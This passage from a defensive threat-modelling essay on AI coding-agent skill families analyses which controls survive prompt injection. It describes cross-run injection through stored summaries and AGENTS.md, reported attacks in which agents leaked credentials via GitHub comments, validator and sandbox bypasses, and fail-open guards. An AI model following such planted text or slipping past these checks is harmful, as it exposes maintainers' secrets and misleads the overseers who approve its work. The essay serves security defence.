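| Triage-issue → summary → draft-fix → test run or pull request | A stranger's diagnosis treated as the project's | None |
| Draft-fix → project folder → a later skill → any of its outputs | A planted file steers later runs | None |

The draft-fix table has no row for a harmful pull request, an ordinary gap similar to Magpie's D.4. The separate tables didn't include the last three paths because those paths go through more than one run.

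A proposal to close an issue can depend on an earlier summary. Suppose a stranger files an issue on Monday about crashes in the program's import feature and claims that the maintainers want all such crashes reported in one place. The maintainers have never said this. Triage-issue writes a fair summary of the issue, including the claim, and the operator approves the summary. On Thursday, a user reports an import crash that destroys data. Find-duplicates reads Monday's summary and proposes closing the new report on the grounds that it belongs in Monday's issue.

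This can happen even when all the mitigations in the earlier rows work as intended. The session was fresh, the token reached only the public tracker, and triage-issue did nothing but post a comment and a label. FD-1's script doesn't intervene, because the issue being closed is the newer one. A filter that looks for instructions would probably find nothing, because the stranger supplied a false fact and find-duplicates drew the conclusion from it.

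TI-3 gave triage-issue its own bot account, which makes the summary look even more reliable. Find-duplicates can check that the comment came from the bot, which stops a stranger from forging a summary but doesn't verify the facts in a genuine one. Magpie has a rule that certain tools trust stored information only if a collaborator wrote it. That rule could fail in the same way if the agent posted a stranger's claim through a collaborator's login.

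The operator can add a row for the combination:

| ID | Category | Adversary | Boundary | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS-1 | Tampering | Outside reporter, through triage-issue's summary | Input → summary → output | A false claim in an issue reappears in the project's summary, and find-duplicates relies on it to propose closing a genuine report | A script gives find-duplicates the original issues without the summaries |

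Removing the arrow this way means the model has to read longer texts. The direct attack in FD-1 is also still possible, because the hostile issue is still there. But the false claim now reaches find-duplicates as something a stranger said, and the operator sees it that way in the approval prompt.

The path through the project folder exists because the operator runs all three skills there. Anything draft-fix leaves in the folder, such as a changed settings file, can affect whichever skill she starts next. Five of the family's six ordered pairs share a store if that folder is counted. If draft-fix worked in a temporary copy of the repository and deleted it afterwards, only three pairs would remain: triage-issue with each of the others, and find-duplicates with draft-fix, which works on the issues that find-duplicates leaves open.

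### OpenAI's duplicate finder

OpenAI's public repository for Codex had a real workflow similar to find-duplicates. Elad Meged of Novee Security presented an attack on this workflow at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the workflow ran Codex in two passes that shared a workspace. An attacker could get the earlier pass to write instructions into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance about a project. The later pass loaded the file as trusted.

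The stranger's text entered the workflow as data in an issue, and the workflow later read it back as configuration. Someone drawing the graph would find this path only if they treated the workspace as a store and considered that an agent might read its own earlier output. Counting pairs of different skills would have missed the path because both passes belonged to the same workflow.

How much damage the attack could have done is less clear. Witts describes the later pass as more privileged. But *Add issue deduplicator workflow (#4628)*, the change that introduced the workflow, gave the job that ran Codex permission only to read the repository's contents, and asked Codex for at most five issue numbers. OpenAI later revised the workflow, so the version Meged attacked may have had more access. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists persistent injection as the main risk demonstrated against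 Codex, but credential theft for the Anthropic and Google agents.

According to Witts, OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs, and Underhill adds that it documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Isolation removes the shared store, as the temporary copy does for draft-fix. The documentation helps other projects only if their maintainers read it. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. That figure covers all three vendors' tools and counts configurations that resemble the vulnerable ones, so an attack may not work on all of them.

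Meged found related faults inside the other two agents, without a second skill. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a validator approved part of a command as harmless text, and another program then treated it as something to run. After Anthropic patched that flaw, he found two more in succession. The last let data leave through requests to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and resembles X4 because the data left through a service with legitimate uses. Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the process that ran commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how the agent decides what to trust when no human is present.

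He tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with default settings, so the results can't be blamed on an operator who granted too much access, as they could be in GitLost.

In Witts's account, all three cases involve one component marking something as safe and a later component using it with more authority than the original decision allowed for. Meged advises security teams to find every label such as "read-only" or "pre-approved" and follow it forward to whatever relies on it. This is the graph method applied to misplaced trust instead of hostile text. It's worth doing both, because a drawing of skills and trackers won't show a validator inside the harness.

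### How likely is a stored instruction to work?

A stored attack succeeds only if an agent saves the hostile text and a later run acts on it. The best recent figures concern whether agents act on a malicious issue in the first place. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July 2026 benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, who generated 696 hostile variants of six issues from two real Python projects, SymPy and requests. Some variants tried to change the agent's instruction files or plant scripts that would run again later.

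The tests covered Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. Vaughan reported in an earlier post that 66.5 per cent of the hostile issues got past every defence, and that Codex Desktop did worst at 79.2 per cent. These figures combine the persistent attacks with other kinds. They also come from variations on only six issues, so the 696 cases provide less independent evidence than 696 unrelated issues would. The figures don't measure how often a later run acts on what an earlier run saved.

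Simple arithmetic shows why that second step matters. Let p be the chance that an agent stores the text, q the chance that any one later run obeys it, and n the number of later runs that read it. If the runs are independent, the chance that the attack works at least once is:

p × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

Suppose p is 50 per cent and q is 5 per cent. The attack then works 2.5 per cent of the time with one later run, and about 32 per cent of the time with 20. These inputs are invented, and real runs aren't independent. A model that ignores a sentence once will probably ignore it again, so the true increase would be smaller. Still, a store that many skills read gives the attacker repeated attempts from one email. Deleting the workspace after each run reduces n to zero for anything saved there.

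## Which mitigations still work when the model follows injected text?

Mitigations still work if they don't depend on the model following instructions. A filesystem sandbox blocks access to a credentials file regardless of what the agent has read. An instruction in a skill file not to open the credentials file works only while the agent follows it, and injected text is meant to override such instructions.

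The test suggested earlier for a steered agent also shows which mitigations still work when the model follows injected text. The tester replaces the model with a short script that requests the worst action available, then checks which controls still stop it.

### The 36 controls, sorted

Apache Magpie's developers number their controls M.1 to M.36 and give the file or human process behind each one, but they don't group the controls by what makes them work. The grouping below is inferred from those entries, and a question mark shows a doubtful case.

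| What makes the control hold | Controls | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox or other runtime | M.14 | 1 |
| Deterministic code | M.16?, M.17, M.20?, M.29, M.34 | 5 |
| A human decision | M.4, M.18, M.21, M.22, M.23, M.27, M.28? | 7 |
| An outside party | M.10, M.15 | 2 |
| The model obeying its instructions | M.1?, M.2, M.3?, M.5, M.6?, M.7, M.8, M.9?, M.11?, M.12?, M.13, M.19, M.24, M.25?, M.26?, M.30, M.31, M.32, M.33?, M.35, M.36 | 21 |

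Most of the doubtful cases combine two kinds of control. For M.20, which keeps security wording out of public pull requests, the list cites only a skill file, but Magpie also has a program that blocks such wording. M.33 reruns a proposed security model against old reports. The agent carries out this mechanical-sounding check by following a skill file, so a misled agent could wrongly report a pass. The last group has 12 controls if every doubtful case is excluded and 24 if every one is included, so at least a third of the list fails when an injection succeeds.

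The count also makes Magpie look weaker than it is, because the filesystem sandbox, the approval prompts and most of the enforcement layer have no M number. The October draft covers them as claimed properties, but the older STRIDE rows can cite only controls that have an M number.

This affects the eight rows about planted text:

| Row | What the planted text attempts | Controls cited | What still holds if the model obeys the text |
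|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 | Change how a report is classified | M.1, M.2, M.6 | None of them |
| A.2 | Get tracker contents into a reply | M.3, M.4 | A person writes the reply |
| A.3 | Change how a report file is imported | M.1, M.5 | None of them |
| A.4 | Make one skill act as another | M.6, M.7 | None of them |
| B.1 | Flip a report between valid and invalid | M.1, M.7, M.11 | None, unless code works out the labels |
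| D.4 | Weaken a security check in the public code | M.1, M.23 | A person reviews the fix |
| F.3 | Add a false known non-finding | M.1, M.2, M.32 | None of them |
| F.5 | Open a pull request that does more than it should | M.2, M.7, M.34 | Code builds the pull request and a person approves it |

Five of the eight rows list only controls that fail when the model follows injected text. The operator still has to confirm any change to the tracker, so those threats do have a defence, but the rows list the wrong one.

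Several citations in a row can also overstate the protection, because the cited controls may fail together. A.1's three controls are all instructions to the same model, and text that makes it ignore one may well make it ignore the others. Suppose each control stops nine attacks in ten. If they failed independently, one attack in a thousand would get through. In the worst case, they all fail on the same attacks and one in ten gets through, the same as with a single control.

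### Three rows checked against the list

**Row A.4** concerns an email that asks the import skill to act as the fixing skill. The developers write that a skill "cannot" invoke another mid-run, citing M.7, but the entry for M.7 describes an authoring convention that nothing enforces during a run. Under that convention, each skill file declares its own scope and reviewers check it.

Two other controls come close to helping. M.15 is called a per-skill credential budget, but it scopes the GitHub token to the repositories that the whole skill family needs. The security family includes the fixing skill, so the import skill may hold a token that can write to the public repository. The vetted-ops tool limits each calling skill to certain operations, but Apache Magpie says this limit is not a security boundary because it won't stop a determined agent.

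That leaves the approval prompt, which A.4 doesn't mention. The row should cite it, and "cannot" should become "should not". To justify the original wording, a project could give the import skill its own token without write access to public code.

In row D.3, a compromised package adds an extra commit to a fix. The row describes signed commits as "required", but according to M.22, adopters are only expected to have such a policy and Magpie can't enforce it, so a project that never adopted the policy doesn't have this control.

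Setting GitHub to reject unsigned commits gives a project more protection, but it wouldn't stop a package that can use the signing key. P3, the compromised dependency, may be able to do so because it runs on the machine where signing happens. A hardware key that needs a touch for each signature would make that harder. Otherwise, D.3 depends on the reviewer noticing a commit that the agent didn't write.

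Row A.1 and cross-skill threat X1 both cite M.1, the redactor, as a mitigation against injected instructions. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0003* (2026), the tool's design document, lists six kinds of personal detail that the redactor replaces: names, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, personal handles, and postal or employer addresses. Each becomes a short code, such as "N-a3f9d2" for a researcher's name. The redactor doesn't search for these details, because the skill has to name every value. A sentence telling the agent to mark a report as invalid would pass through unchanged.

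The redactor may also run too late. As described, the skill fetches an email, picks out the people mentioned, and then calls the redactor. By then, the model seems to have read the original text, including any instructions in it.

Apache Magpie's *Privacy-LLM setup* explains that the redactor protects people a reporter mentions who never chose to be in the conversation. If their details are missing from the text the agent works on, a misled agent has less to leak. But the reporter's identity and the technical details of the vulnerability remain in that text. According to the RFC, the redactor doesn't, on its own, stop an injection from sending private data out.

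X1's mitigation is also applied inconsistently. The developers write that every skill applies the redactor to every untrusted read, but the RFC gives a redaction step to only three of the eight skills in its table, those that import, synchronise and invalidate reports. It assumes that tracker entries are already redacted when the fixing, deduplicating and CVE skills read them. That is reasonable for privacy, but it means the second check promised in X1 often doesn't happen.

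The developers list M.1 in five STRIDE rows, all for planted-text threats it can't stop. They should probably move it to the disclosure rows, none of which include it.

### Quotes, labels and files

M.2 separates instructions from data in three ways. The import skill puts the email inside a code block, so GitHub displays it literally and doesn't load tracking images. If the skill detects an injection, it adds a warning above the text for later skills. Five skills also repeat the rule that outside content is data, because a harness may compress a long session and lose the project's general instructions.

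The code block reliably changes how GitHub displays its contents, but a model processes the block as more text. The warning appears only if the import skill recognises the injection, so it won't appear in X1, which begins with the skill failing to recognise it.

These measures take almost no effort and are worth using, but a rule in a skill file can fail even without an attacker. Apache Magpie's *Pattern catalogue*, a collection of examples for skill authors, describes a skill whose read-only rule was in a note below a table of actions. The agent missed the rule and followed the table, which included a command that wrote to GitHub. The catalogue recommends putting such rules first and claims they will take priority over later steps. This probably helps, but nothing enforces the priority.

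Testing these controls is harder than testing a sandbox. The catalogue's minimum test suite has four cases, one of which contains an injected instruction that the agent should report without following. If a skill passes n independent runs with no failures, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 26 per cent after ten clean runs and about 3 per cent after a hundred. Both figures apply only to the wording tested, and an attacker can choose different wording. In the July 2026 benchmark described earlier, most of the hostile issues got past every defence. That result would be different for another skill or model, but it gives little reason to assume that a label will work.

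Magpie requires agents to write untrusted text to a file, which protects the shell but not the model. This lets an agent that isn't following injected instructions handle hostile text without accidentally running it. A steered agent could write a different command, so the rule can't contain it.

The Pattern catalogue's example of how to call the redactor seems to break the rule, because it puts the content directly in a shell command. An author who copies that example could reintroduce a flaw that Magpie has already fixed. The vetted-ops tool avoids the problem for its own operations because it doesn't use a shell.

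### The sandbox and the network allowlist

According to Apache Magpie, its secure setup has four layers: a wrapper that starts the agent in a clean environment, a filesystem sandbox, permission rules in the harness, and forced confirmation of changes that other people can see. The first two help even when the agent is trying to get at a secret, because they can keep it from reading a token and then posting it.

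Some permission rules are much weaker than others. The harness enforces bans on opening particular files with its built-in file-reading tool, but Magpie's developers treat bans on particular shell commands as advice to the agent and rely on the network allowlist instead. The sandbox also won't protect a secret left in the project folder if an attacker knows it's there.

The operator has to turn these protections on. Sophos, a security company, notes that agent sandboxes are often optional, including the one in Claude Code. Magpie requires its secure setup for its security skills but only recommends it for the others. Without that setup, the agent can read and write whatever the operator's account can. Public issues come from the least trusted people, but someone trying a triage skill on them might reasonably think a sandbox isn't worth the trouble.

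The network allowlist, M.14, would stop an agent from sending a report to an unknown server, but not from sending it through GitHub, which has to be on the list.

The RFC also warns that some network traffic from shell commands bypasses the sandbox's proxy. To close this gap, Magpie offers an optional gateway that refuses connections to unlisted hosts before they open. According to the threat model, the gateway covers only programs that honour its proxy settings, so the RFC overstates the protection when it claims that private data "physically cannot" reach an unlisted host. The gateway also can't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic, and the setup process doesn't install it yet.

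### The enforcement layer

Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* describes a program in the enforcement layer that inspects each shell command before it runs and blocks those that break a rule, regardless of any argument in the issue text. The developers wrote it because a model may stop following an instruction in a skill file after forty tool calls, or after reading an issue that argues persuasively against it.

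Most of the seven checks listed on the page prevent nuisances, such as notifying uninvolved maintainers. One protects the embargo by refusing any public pull request whose title or description mentions a CVE number or security fix, but it doesn't cover comments.

The components behave differently when they break:

| Component | What it decides | What happens on an error |
|---|---|---|
| agent-guard | Whether a shell command breaks a rule | Usually lets the command run |
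| vetted-ops | Whether an operation is in the catalogue and within policy | Refuses |
| Privacy checker | Whether every configured model is approved for private content | Refuses |
| sandbox-lint | Whether the shipped settings are still safe | Fails the check |
| container-gateway | What a container may reach | By default, allows network access with a warning; a stricter mode refuses |

A component fails open if it allows the action when an error occurs, and fails closed if it refuses. Failing open is a reasonable choice for agent-guard because every shell command passes through it. A bug that made it refuse them all would stop all work, and the operator would probably uninstall it. But this argument is much stronger for the check on stray notifications than for the check on embargoed wording. The embargo check could fail closed on its own, though this would occasionally block a pull request.

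The behaviour also depends on the harness. Codex doesn't block the command when the guard hits an error or times out. Goose lets commands through if the guard program is missing, but blocks them if the hook that calls it crashes. The developers recommend testing the guard after installation by attempting a forbidden command, and this test is worth repeating after each harness update.

Even a working agent-guard checks only shell commands, and the agent may have separate tools for files, browsers and other services. Maintainers can also override a check for one command. The developers make these overrides visible in the transcript, but state that this visibility doesn't restrain a steered agent. The guard will therefore catch an honest agent that forgets the embargo, but will catch a steered one only if it doesn't use the override. These limits are why the table above lists M.20 as doubtful.

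Deterministic code also has bugs. Magpie's developers tested their threat model on about 40 items from the project's history, and six of them concerned commands that agent-guard misread or failed to recognise. A developer can fix such a bug in code and add a test for it, whereas adding a sentence to a skill file gives no comparable assurance.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control. He had worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Text in issues, comments and pull-request titles led three agents running on GitHub to expose credentials. The attacker needed no server to collect the credentials, because the agents published them on GitHub.

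Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* gives these outcomes:

| Agent | What it exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Its Anthropic key and a GitHub token, in a pull-request comment | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, or critical |
| Gemini CLI Action | Its Gemini key, in a public issue comment | Google paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | GitHub first called it a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500 |

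In the Copilot result, which is the most relevant here, credentials got out despite three runtime protections: GitHub filtered secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned output for secrets and limited network access. One of the agent's processes still had the secrets that GitHub had removed from another, and the data left through an ordinary GitHub operation that the firewall had to permit.

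A control can run outside the model and still fail. Filters and scanners have to recognise every route by which a secret can leave and every form it can take. Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach is simpler and doesn't require anyone to anticipate the attack. GitHub's security roadmap, published in March, included more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic. The narrower scoping seems more valuable, given how the data left.

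Elad Meged's work on Claude Code, described earlier, supports the same preference. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he explains that he learned from each of Anthropic's patches where the line between safe and unsafe had moved, and so where to look next. Each patch closed the hole he had reported, so he doesn't call them careless.

### What can an approval catch?

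Seven of Magpie's 33 rows cite a control from the human group, and five more mention a human check in passing. Every change a skill makes outside the machine is also supposed to wait for the operator's approval. If she reads carefully, this is one of the strongest controls available, because injected text can't approve the change for her.

Apache Magpie's developers rank avoiding prompt fatigue above almost every other design principle, including security. They argue that an operator who sees too many prompts will start approving them by reflex. The agent therefore shouldn't ask for approval for ordinary reads, and should ask once for each change, showing the exact command and its target. This is sensible, but the developers give no figures for how often operators approve proposals or how many bad ones they miss.

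In the developers' example, 200 pull requests took the operator ten minutes. At thirty seconds each, they would take an hour and forty minutes. She may still prefer that to doing the work without an agent, but the agent saves less time than the ten-minute figure suggests.

Magpie groups similar proposals to make review easier. An operator can look at forty suggested duplicates together, remove any that seem wrong and approve the rest, which is easier than switching between different kinds of questions. But if an attacker has caused one of those closures, the thirty-nine good ones around it make it look routine. In the invented family, the operator could approve labels in bulk but review closures one at a time, since a wrongly closed bug may go unnoticed for months.

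The content of an approval prompt matters as much as the time the reviewer spends on it. A steered agent also writes the explanation of its own proposal, so a reviewer who relies on that explanation is partly relying on the attacker's account. The prompt should instead show facts collected by the harness or a script, such as the exact command and the original issues.

The action carried out must also match the one she approved. The Pattern catalogue tells skills to fetch an item again just before changing it, and to stop if somebody else has changed its state. Magpie is stricter about patches. Any tool that applies a patch must record a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact contents, when a person reviews it, and refuse to apply a patch with a different hash. Magpie doesn't ship such a tool yet. The same check would work for a comment or closure.

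Approval can't prevent harm that happens before it, such as when draft-fix runs its tests or an agent reads private material. It also works badly for subtle code changes. An operator can easily reject a pull request that deletes a security check, but may miss one that swaps the order of two checks.

She could measure her error rate by asking a colleague to add a few wrong proposals to the queue, with a script that prevents them from taking effect. If she catches ten out of ten, her true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent by the formula above. She would learn much more from missing three of ten, and should then stop treating approval as the main defence.

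### Designs that expect the model to be misled

A developer can design the system so that an injection achieves little even if the model follows it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

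The simplest of their patterns lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results. A more flexible one has the model choose its sequence of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, so a hostile issue can't add another call. A third uses one model to plan and call tools without ever reading the untrusted text, and a second model, which has no tools, to read it.

In the two-model version of triage-issue, a model with no tools could read the stranger's issue and return one of twelve labels. A script would check that the answer is on the list, and another program would apply it. An attacker could still get the wrong label applied, but couldn't make the agent read a private report. The operator would have to drop the written summary or keep it away from the other skills, since free text could carry the attacker's instructions to whatever reads it next.

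*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops the two-model idea further in a system called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a small program. A second extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks that information against a policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid putting text from the private tracker into a public comment.

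On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The seven-point loss is modest, although somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. The benchmark tasks weren't issue triage, so the loss for a maintainer could be larger or smaller. CaMeL can't verify whether statements are true, so a summary could still be wrong if a stranger falsely claims that the maintainers want all import crashes in one issue.

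The separate writing jobs in GitHub Agentic Workflows, described earlier, are less strict than CaMeL because the agent still chooses which permitted outputs to request after reading a stranger's issue. In GitLost, a comment was the only output the attack needed.

| Design | What a misled model can't do | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | Invent an action | It chooses a permitted action wrongly | Can't handle unexpected requests |
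| Plan before reading | Add a tool call | It puts false or hostile text into a planned call | Can't change course after reading |
| Separate reader with no tools | Call tools | It returns a wrong answer | Loses free-text results, or must isolate them |
| CaMeL | Change the program or break a data policy | It extracts a false fact, or the policy is too loose | Seven points on AgentDojo, plus the work of writing policies |
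| GitHub's separate writing jobs | Write directly | It requests a harmful but permitted output | Each kind of output needs setting up in advance |

Magpie's vetted-ops is closest to the first design. It has a catalogue of permitted operations and a policy that fixes which repository they affect. But the agent can still see results and use other tools, so the catalogue restricts only the operations that go through it.

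Triage-issue and find-duplicates suit these designs because their useful results are mostly labels and links. Draft-fix does not, because it has to read an unfamiliar bug, search the code, try a change and react when a test fails, so a plan written beforehand would often be wrong. Its container limits what the test run can damage, but the pull request still depends on review. The operator can add a script that blocks any change to the release pipeline, the skill files or the harness settings. A human would then have to fix bugs in those files, which is a minor drawback for a project where most bugs are in the program itself.

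## How should the remaining risk be recorded?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation and that the project accepts. Each entry needs to include the gap, the reason for accepting it, who accepted it, and an observable event that reopens the decision. "If the risk grows" doesn't qualify, because nobody can tell when it happened.

The record should give the reason for accepting a risk, because that reason can stop being true. An operator might accept a weak setting because nobody else uses her machine, and then lend the machine to a colleague. The record should also name someone who will answer for the decision, preferably someone who would suffer if it turned out badly. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for groups that develop web standards, also asks them to make visible the responsibilities they leave to others. People often confuse these with risks they have accepted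 themselves.

### Magpie's eleven accepted gaps

Apache Magpie lists eleven gaps, with a reason and a trigger for each. It doesn't group them, so the "kind" column below is an interpretation.

| No. | Gap | Kind | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A public patch can reveal the bug it fixes | Intrinsic | A policy decision to keep fixes private until the advisory |
| 4 | A maintainer can relax the sandbox on her own machine | Intrinsic | A way to verify the sandbox settings used in a run |
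| 1 | Some skills don't call the redactor | Unfinished | A new Drafting skill, or a reported miss in a skill that doesn't explicitly call the redactor |
| 5 | Nobody has scheduled red-team exercises | Unfinished | Automatic: a re-audit before version 1.1 |
| 2 | Magpie doesn't limit floods of mail | Handed to list moderators | A reported case of an exhausted budget or GitHub quota |
| 8 | The rules for crediting agents may change | Handed to the foundation | New guidance from its lawyers or the project's governing body |
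| 10 | Commit signing depends on each project's policy | Handed to adopters | A way to verify signing, or a foundation-wide mandate |
| 11 | Adopters get no template for rotating tokens | Handed to adopters | Somebody drafts the template, or reports misuse of an old token |
| 6 | Bans on shell commands are only advice | Limit of the harness | A harness that enforces them |
| 9 | Nothing forces a skill to keep to its own role | Limit of the harness | A reported case of drift, or a way to enforce the role |
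| 7 | Magpie trusts any web certificate the operating system trusts | Design choice | A published compromise of a certificate issuer that affects the permitted hosts |

Entry 3 is intrinsic because anyone can compare the code before and after a public fix and work out what was wrong. The project can only shorten the time between the fix and the release. A private pull request would have done this, but the developers chose to make fixes in public.

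The history of entry 1 leaves it unclear which skills call the redactor. In pull request 81, which implemented the findings of a security audit, Potiuk improved how the redactor matches names with odd spacing or capitals, but postponed deciding which skills should call it and when. Yet Apache Magpie's *RFC* on the redactor lists its connection to skills as implemented in the earlier pull request 50. Perhaps that change connected only some skills. A register should name any that still don't call the redactor.

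For the entries handed to others, Magpie's team can't accept the risk on behalf of a project it has had no contact with. The Apache Software Foundation advises anyone who deploys software to write a wider threat model for their own system, using the software's threat models as input. An adopter could start by copying entries 2, 10 and 11 into its own register, then either fixing each risk or naming someone responsible for it.

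Magpie's entries have no names or dates, and the developers attribute acceptance to "the security team". Apache APISIX (2026), the threat model of another Apache project, names the maintainer who confirmed one of its rules and gives the date. That rule concerns reports against old releases, but the same format would work for an accepted risk.

### Which triggers would anyone notice?

The public events are the easiest to notice, because a certificate issuer's compromise makes the news and the foundation announces its policies. Someone still has to connect the announcement to the risk entry it affects, so each trigger needs a person who watches for it.

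Triggers that depend on a report are less reliable. A mail flood is easy to notice because the import run hits a limit and stops, but the adopter still has to tell Magpie. A skill that drifts out of its role may leave no sign. If the import skill proposes a code change, an alert operator will probably refuse it without reporting it. If she approves it without noticing the drift, she won't know there is anything to report. Misuse of an old token could look like the agent's own activity.

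Several triggers reopen an entry when a remedy becomes available but not when harm occurs. If a maintainer left the credentials folder open and an attacker stole a token from it, entry 4 would not be reopened, because its only trigger is a new way of verifying settings. Half of entry 11's trigger is circular, because it requires someone to draft the missing template, which is also the fix.

A new Drafting skill is supposed to reopen entry 1, and this trigger seems to have fired already. In May, the developers described `security-issue-fix` as the only Drafting skill that had shipped, but others have shipped since, including one that fixes problems found by automated code checks. The entry's text has hardly changed. The developers may have reconsidered the gap and reached the same conclusion, in which case the register should record when they did.

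*Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) suggests broader reasons to update a threat model, including any security incident, a prominent attack on somebody else's product, and a regular review, perhaps annual. After an attack elsewhere, it recommends asking whether the same kind of attack could work on one's own product. GitLost, in which planted text led an agent answering an issue to search private repositories, would have been a reason to reread entry 9 in July. An expiry date on every entry would also help, because it would prompt a review even if nobody files a report.

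### The unscheduled quarterly exercise

The May version of Apache Steward's *Security threat model* already included two statements about red-team exercises, in which people attack their own system to find out what fails. According to entry 5, nobody has scheduled one, but further down the developers list a quarterly exercise against personas P1 to P5 under commitments.

They are compatible only if the quarterly cadence is a plan that hasn't started. Six months had passed by the November revision, which was enough time for two exercises. The developers intend to record findings as changes to the threat model, but none of the four entries in its change log mentions an exercise. An exercise could have taken place and found nothing, but a security team deciding whether to enable a skill can't tell.

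The fallback is a re-audit before Magpie 1.1. That deadline could be a long way off, since the last release was 0.1.0 and the development version is 0.9.0. The deadline also changes whenever the release date changes.

The audit recommended a smaller exercise, which Potiuk describes in the pull request as quarterly throwaway pull requests whose code comments encourage the maintainer to approve them. These would test the approval step in the skills that triage pull requests, whereas entry 5 describes an exercise against the security skills. The smaller test probably takes little enough effort to run while the larger one is pending. Either way, entry 5 needs a calendar date and an organiser.

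### Claims, disclaimers and false friends

The October draft added a list of properties Magpie claims to provide, now 36 of them, and 17 that it disclaims. Each claim has a severity, a symptom that would show a violation, and any conditions that apply. One claim is that Magpie drafts email and never sends it. The condition is that the operator uses Magpie's own mail tools, and the symptom is a sent message.

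A project can record an accepted gap as a condition on a claim. Magpie claims to remove the personal details of people mentioned in a report before the model sees them, provided that the skill calls the redactor. The claim therefore does not cover a skill affected by entry 1.

The table of disclaimers has a column for a "false friend", a feature that looks like a protection and isn't. These are some of the more useful ones:

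| What Magpie doesn't provide | False friend |
|---|---|
| D1: a guarantee that the model follows the skill file | A line in the file that forbids an action |
| D3: protection from an operator who relaxes the sandbox | A settings check that covers only the shipped settings |
| D4: containment by `agent-guard` | The guard itself, which checks policy on certain commands |
| D7: inspection of outgoing data | A list of permitted hosts, any of which could carry data out |
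| D11: codes that nobody can link to a person | The redactor's codes, which are pseudonyms |

D11 concerns the redactor, which always turns the same name into the same code. Someone who suspects that a particular researcher appears in a redacted report can compute the code for her name and look for a match.

Only ten of the 17 disclaimers include a false friend, and the other seven rows cite a source instead. Some of the seven have obvious candidates. For example, according to D17, Magpie's archive tool can't distinguish an empty search result from a lack of access. The false friend is the empty result, which an operator could easily take as proof that nobody has discussed the bug.

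Entries 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 became disclaimers in October. Reporters can learn from a disclaimer what to expect, but it has no trigger, so the triggers are now recorded only in the appendix that preserves the May model. If the developers remove that appendix, they should move the triggers first.

### Who confirmed the claim?

Magpie's developers attach a provenance tag to each statement in the new model to show where it came from:

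- **Documented**: a maintainer wrote it in a file in the repository.
- **Maintainer**, with a month: a member of the project's governing committee confirmed it on the record.
- **Assumption**: a cautious default that nobody has ratified.
- **Inferred**: somebody deduced it from the code, or from the absence of a feature.

The last two carry the number of an open question for the maintainers. An inferred statement can never justify closing a report, and under the strict policy that Magpie adopted in November, neither can an assumption. Without this rule, an agent that helped write the threat model could guess that some behaviour was intentional, and the project could later dismiss a genuine report because of that guess.

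All 36 claims and 17 disclaimers now have one of the first two tags. These tags show that somebody vouched for a statement, but not that the software behaves that way. For example, one documented claim is that certain installations stop if a version tag has moved, but for Magpie itself the agent performs that check by following a skill file.

### Routing a report

When someone reports a vulnerability in Magpie, the triager asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

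| Step | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the report exactly match a known non-finding? | Known non-finding |
| 2 | Does it concern an unsupported component? | Out of model |
| 3 | Does it need an unsupported configuration? | Out of model |
| 4 | Did a dependency fail although Magpie used it as documented? | Out of model |
| 5 | Must the attacker control a trusted input, such as reviewed settings? | Out of model |
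| 6 | Must the attacker have an ability the model excludes? | Out of model |
| 7 | Does it concern a disclaimed property? | By design |
| 8 | Does it violate a claimed property? | Valid, or valid as hardening if the misuse is easy to prevent |
| 9 | None of these | Gap in the model |

Triagers choose from a fixed list of outcomes, so they can't dismiss a report by inventing a reason such as "unlikely" or "low priority". A report that reveals a gap in the threat model goes to the maintainers and also prompts a revision of the model.

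In the developers' worked example of a valid report, Magpie's GitLab tool follows a redirect to another host and sends its access token there. The list of known non-findings is empty, the project supports the tool, and the setup is ordinary. The fault is in Magpie's own code, and the attacker doesn't need to control a trusted input. The developers count the network attacker (P4) as in scope, so the report passes step 6. No disclaimer applies. At step 8, the tool's behaviour violates the claim that certain tools don't forward credentials to another host, so the report is valid and critical.

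Step 6 is less plausible than the example suggests, because P4 would normally have to break web encryption to forge a redirect, and the threat model excludes that ability. A triager who applies the model literally could close the report for that reason. The step would be more plausible if the redirect came from a misconfigured or compromised server.

The claim names eight tools, and the maintainers haven't yet confirmed it for every tool. If the same bug turned up in a ninth, the report would therefore reach step 9 and the maintainers would have to decide. The missing confirmation delays the reporter but doesn't stop her.

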